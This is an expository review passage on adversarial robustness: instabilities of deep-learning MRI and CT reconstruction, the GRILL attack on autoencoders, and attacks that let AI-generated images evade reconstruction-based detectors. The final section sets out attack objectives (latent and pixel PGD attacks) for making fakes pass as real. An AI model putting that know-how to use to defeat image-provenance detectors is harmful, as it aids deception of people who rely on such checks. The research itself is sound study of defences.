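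Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, looked for a small image perturbation s that makes ‖f(y + As) − f(y)‖ large, where f is the network. This is a maximum-damage attack with a scanner in front. They also added card symbols and letters to the images, as stand-ins for details such as a tumour, and gave some networks more measurements than in training. They tested six networks, two of them for CT:

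| Network | Tiny perturbations | Added symbols or letters | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Noise hides details | Preserved | Not possible |
| Deep MRI | Severe artefacts | Preserved | Better |
| MRI-VN | Severe artefacts | Partly lost | No better |
| Med 50 (CT) | Moderately unstable | Not reported | Worse |
| Ell 50 (CT) | Not reported | Lost entirely | Much worse |
| DAGAN (MRI) | Not reported | Badly blurred | Worse |

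Antun and colleagues found the instability in the first column paradoxical. Some instability is unavoidable in a classifier, because its output has to jump from one label to another somewhere, but stable and accurate methods for reconstructing these scans already existed. The same perturbations barely changed the compressed-sensing reconstructions.

But those perturbations were designed to fool the networks. In *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020) argued that a fair test has to attack the classical method as well. Their classical method was total-variation (TV) minimisation, which looks for an image that fits the measurements and has the smallest total difference between neighbouring pixels. TV minimisation is iterative, so they attacked it by backpropagating through its steps. They perturbed the measurements directly, up to a fixed ℓ2 limit,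 to maximise the distance between the reconstruction and the true image. They also reported errors as numbers, whereas Antun and colleagues had mostly shown pictures.

They trained more than 25 networks, and the table compares two of them with TV. U-Net cleans up a rough first reconstruction, while ItNet alternates such clean-ups with steps that bring the image closer to fitting the measurements. The table gives noise relative to the size of the measurements and error relative to the size of the image.

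| Images and noise level | Noise | TV | U-Net | ItNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10% | Adversarial | 50.9% | 25.1% | 18.1% |
| | Gaussian | 34.2% | 12.4% | 7.3% |
| Random ellipses, 8% | Adversarial | 20.7% | 20.4% | 19.0% |
| | Gaussian | 5.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% |
| Knee MRI, 2.5% | Adversarial | 13.0% | 9.8% | 9.2% |
| Knee MRI, none | None | 8.4% | 8.2% | 7.1% |

So the networks were at least as robust as TV at these levels, although TV was slightly better on the ellipses at 0.5% adversarial noise (2.5% error against ItNet's 2.8%).

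Genzel and colleagues describe the gap between adversarial and Gaussian noise as comparable for all methods, which is true of the difference between the errors but not of their ratio. On the ellipses, the error under adversarial noise is 7.6 times the error under Gaussian noise for ItNet and 3.8 times for TV, mainly because ItNet's error under Gaussian noise is so small.

At the highest noise level, the networks' reconstructions contained false ellipses. The same ellipses appeared when Genzel and colleagues used total variation (TV) minimization to reconstruct from measurements perturbed to attack ItNet, so the attack had added them to the data. Perturbations made for TV did not transfer to the networks.

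Genzel and colleagues traced some instability to training on noiseless measurements. On an MNIST digit, the error of an ItNet trained that way rose sharply at about 15% adversarial noise, and adding Gaussian noise during training prevented this. The same method had barely helped classifiers in 2014. Genzel and colleagues suspected that the networks Antun's team tested had also been trained without noise, but this can't explain all the failures, because AUTOMAP's training data contained white noise.

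Their most useful experiment for comparing reconstructions with labels fed each method's reconstructions to a digit classifier. As the noise limit grew, the classifier's accuracy fell from almost perfect to zero. In the example they printed, every reconstruction still looked like a 9, whether it came from TV or a network. A stable reconstruction can therefore carry a perturbation that changes the classifier's label.

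A reconstruction with low ℓ2 error can still lack small details, because a missing speck barely changes that error. Genzel and colleagues note that even the winning networks in a public MRI contest missed tiny signs of disease. Sampling along vertical lines rather than radial ones also made both TV and a network more fragile, because a small change in the measurements could then correspond to a large change in the image.

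Later work reports both instability and robustness in reconstruction networks. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) describes strong theoretical evidence that networks can't be both highly accurate and stable, even on linear problems, but shows that they can be very robust relative to the noise when noise levels are high. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, reports that Darestani and colleagues found classical methods sensitive to such perturbations as well, and the networks more robust. A 2025 review, *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, describes instability and invented details as inevitable in many cases, but recommends similar caution with conventional ways of speeding up a scan.

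### GRILL and the weak attack

A measured robustness margin depends on the attack used. In *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual attacks on autoencoders are weakened by gradients that become too small. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposed weights of each layer, and the singular values of those weights are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks vectors in particular directions. A singular value of 0.001 shrinks the corresponding part of the gradient a thousandfold, and three such layers shrink it a billionfold. The attack then stalls, and the autoencoder looks more robust than it is, much as with gradient masking in classifiers.

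Their attack, GRILL, maximises a product within a max-norm ball:

D_out · (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ₋₁)

D_out is the distance between the attacked and clean outputs, and Dₖ is the same distance measured after layer k. By the product rule, the gradient is

(D₁ + … + Dₙ₋₁)·∇D_out + D_out·(∇D₁ + … + ∇Dₙ₋₁)

If ∇D_out shrinks as it backpropagates through the decoder, the early layers still provide a direction through the second part. All distances are zero at the clean image, so GRILL starts with a small random perturbation.

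Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested five autoencoders. NVAE is a deep VAE with many layers of codes, DiffAE decodes with a diffusion model, and MAE learns by filling in masked parts of images. For each model they computed one perturbation to add to every image, then measured the ℓ2 change in the output over 2,000 images. The gains are relative to the strongest plain attack they ran. The last column shows results with a defence that moves the code towards more likely values before decoding. Both attacks take this defence into account.

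| Model | Near-zero singular values | Max-norm limit | Gain | Gain with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | In many layers | 0.025 to 0.05 | 38% to 57% | Up to 102% |
| DiffAE | In the last encoder layer | 0.21 to 0.30 | 14% to 16% | Up to 15% |
| TC-VAE | None | 0.04 to 0.07 | Up to 13% | Up to 35% |
| β-VAE | None | 0.04 to 0.07 | About level | Up to 78% |
| MAE | None | 0.05 to 0.09 | About level | None |

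GRILL also degraded the answers of Gemma 3, a model that describes images in words, more than five other attacks did.

The gains are convincing evidence that the older attacks missed worse perturbations, but I'm less sure about the explanation. A layer that shrinks the gradient on the backward pass shrinks the perturbation by the same factor on the forward pass, so in a linear network a small gradient would mean that the output really is insensitive to the perturbation. Small singular values can hide a weakness only in a nonlinear network, where a direction that looks flat near the image can become steep further out. All the attacks also used Adam, which rescales small gradients. And TC-VAE has no near-zero singular values, yet GRILL gained up to 13% on it, which the paper takes as a sign of some further benefit. Multiplying by D_out does help, since dropping it weakened the attack on both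 NVAE and DiffAE.

The comparison also lacks an output attack on NVAE and DiffAE. Decoding takes a lot of compute in these two models, so Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran only GRILL and the latent attack, both on the encoder alone. The largest gains in the undefended tests are therefore gains over latent attacks only. The output attack is worth testing on these models because it succeeded on DRAW in 2018, where the latent attack failed.

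GRILL weakens the claim that autoencoders in general are robust, but it doesn't show that they are as easy to fool as classifiers. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues found that autoencoders resist attacks better than classifiers do. They used small VAEs and attacks that aimed at one chosen image. GRILL gained least on undefended β-VAE and MAE. β-VAE is the closer of the two to the 2016 models, so the apparent resistance of those models doesn't look like an illusion caused by this particular fault. The fault does partly explain NVAE's apparent resistance. The limits for NVAE start at about 6 grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, which is close to what researchers use against classifiers. DiffAE needed far larger perturbations, with a smallest limit of about 27 grey levels even on a scale from −1 to 1. The experiments included no attack on a classifier for comparison, and a large ℓ2 change is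 an easier goal than a chosen face.

### A threshold brings the label back

Some detectors of AI-generated images classify an image by how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs it. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate a code and then decode it with an autoencoder. That autoencoder tends to reconstruct the model's own images more accurately than real photographs. A detector can therefore compute the reconstruction error e(x) and flag the image as generated when e(x) is below a threshold T. The threshold restores a decision boundary, so an attacker who wants a generated image to pass as real tries to raise e(x) − T above zero, and this difference plays the same role as the logit margin in an attack on a classifier.

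Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, published in August, tried two versions. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, they are:

- **Latent attack:** maximise ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖₂
- **Pixel attack:** maximise LPIPS(x + δ, D(E(x + δ)))

LPIPS, which the detectors also use, is a distance based on a trained network's features. It matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. The latent attack again has zero gradient at the clean image. The pixel attack compares the attacked image with its own reconstruction, so it can start from the autoencoder's existing error. Both attacks used 20 steps of PGD from a random start in the max-norm ball.

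Demchenko and colleagues attacked 300 generated images from Midjourney, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, left 100 real photographs unchanged, and tested three detectors, AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD. These detectors have no fixed threshold, so the paper reports AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image. Guessing gives 0.5. At ε = 3/255 or 4/255, the scores were generally at or below 0.5. A score below 0.5 means that, more often than not, the detector ranks the real photograph as more suspicious than the fake.

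The pixel attack was stronger but changed the images more. At 3/255, its images had an LPIPS distance from the originals of about 0.38, compared with 0.24 for the latent attack. Perturbations made with one autoencoder also worked on detectors that used another. Light JPEG compression helped the detectors slightly, but heavier compression cancelled the benefit.

The attacker has an unusual advantage here, because anyone who generates an image with an open model already has its autoencoder and therefore white-box access. One part of RDD, which the main tests left out, did withstand attack. It measures how well the generator's diffusion network removes noise from the code. On 100 Midjourney images, this score began near chance and improved as the attack grew stronger, because the perturbation pushed the fakes away from the images the diffusion network handles well. Including it made RDD considerably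 harder to fool with the latent attack, but helped much less against the pixel attack.
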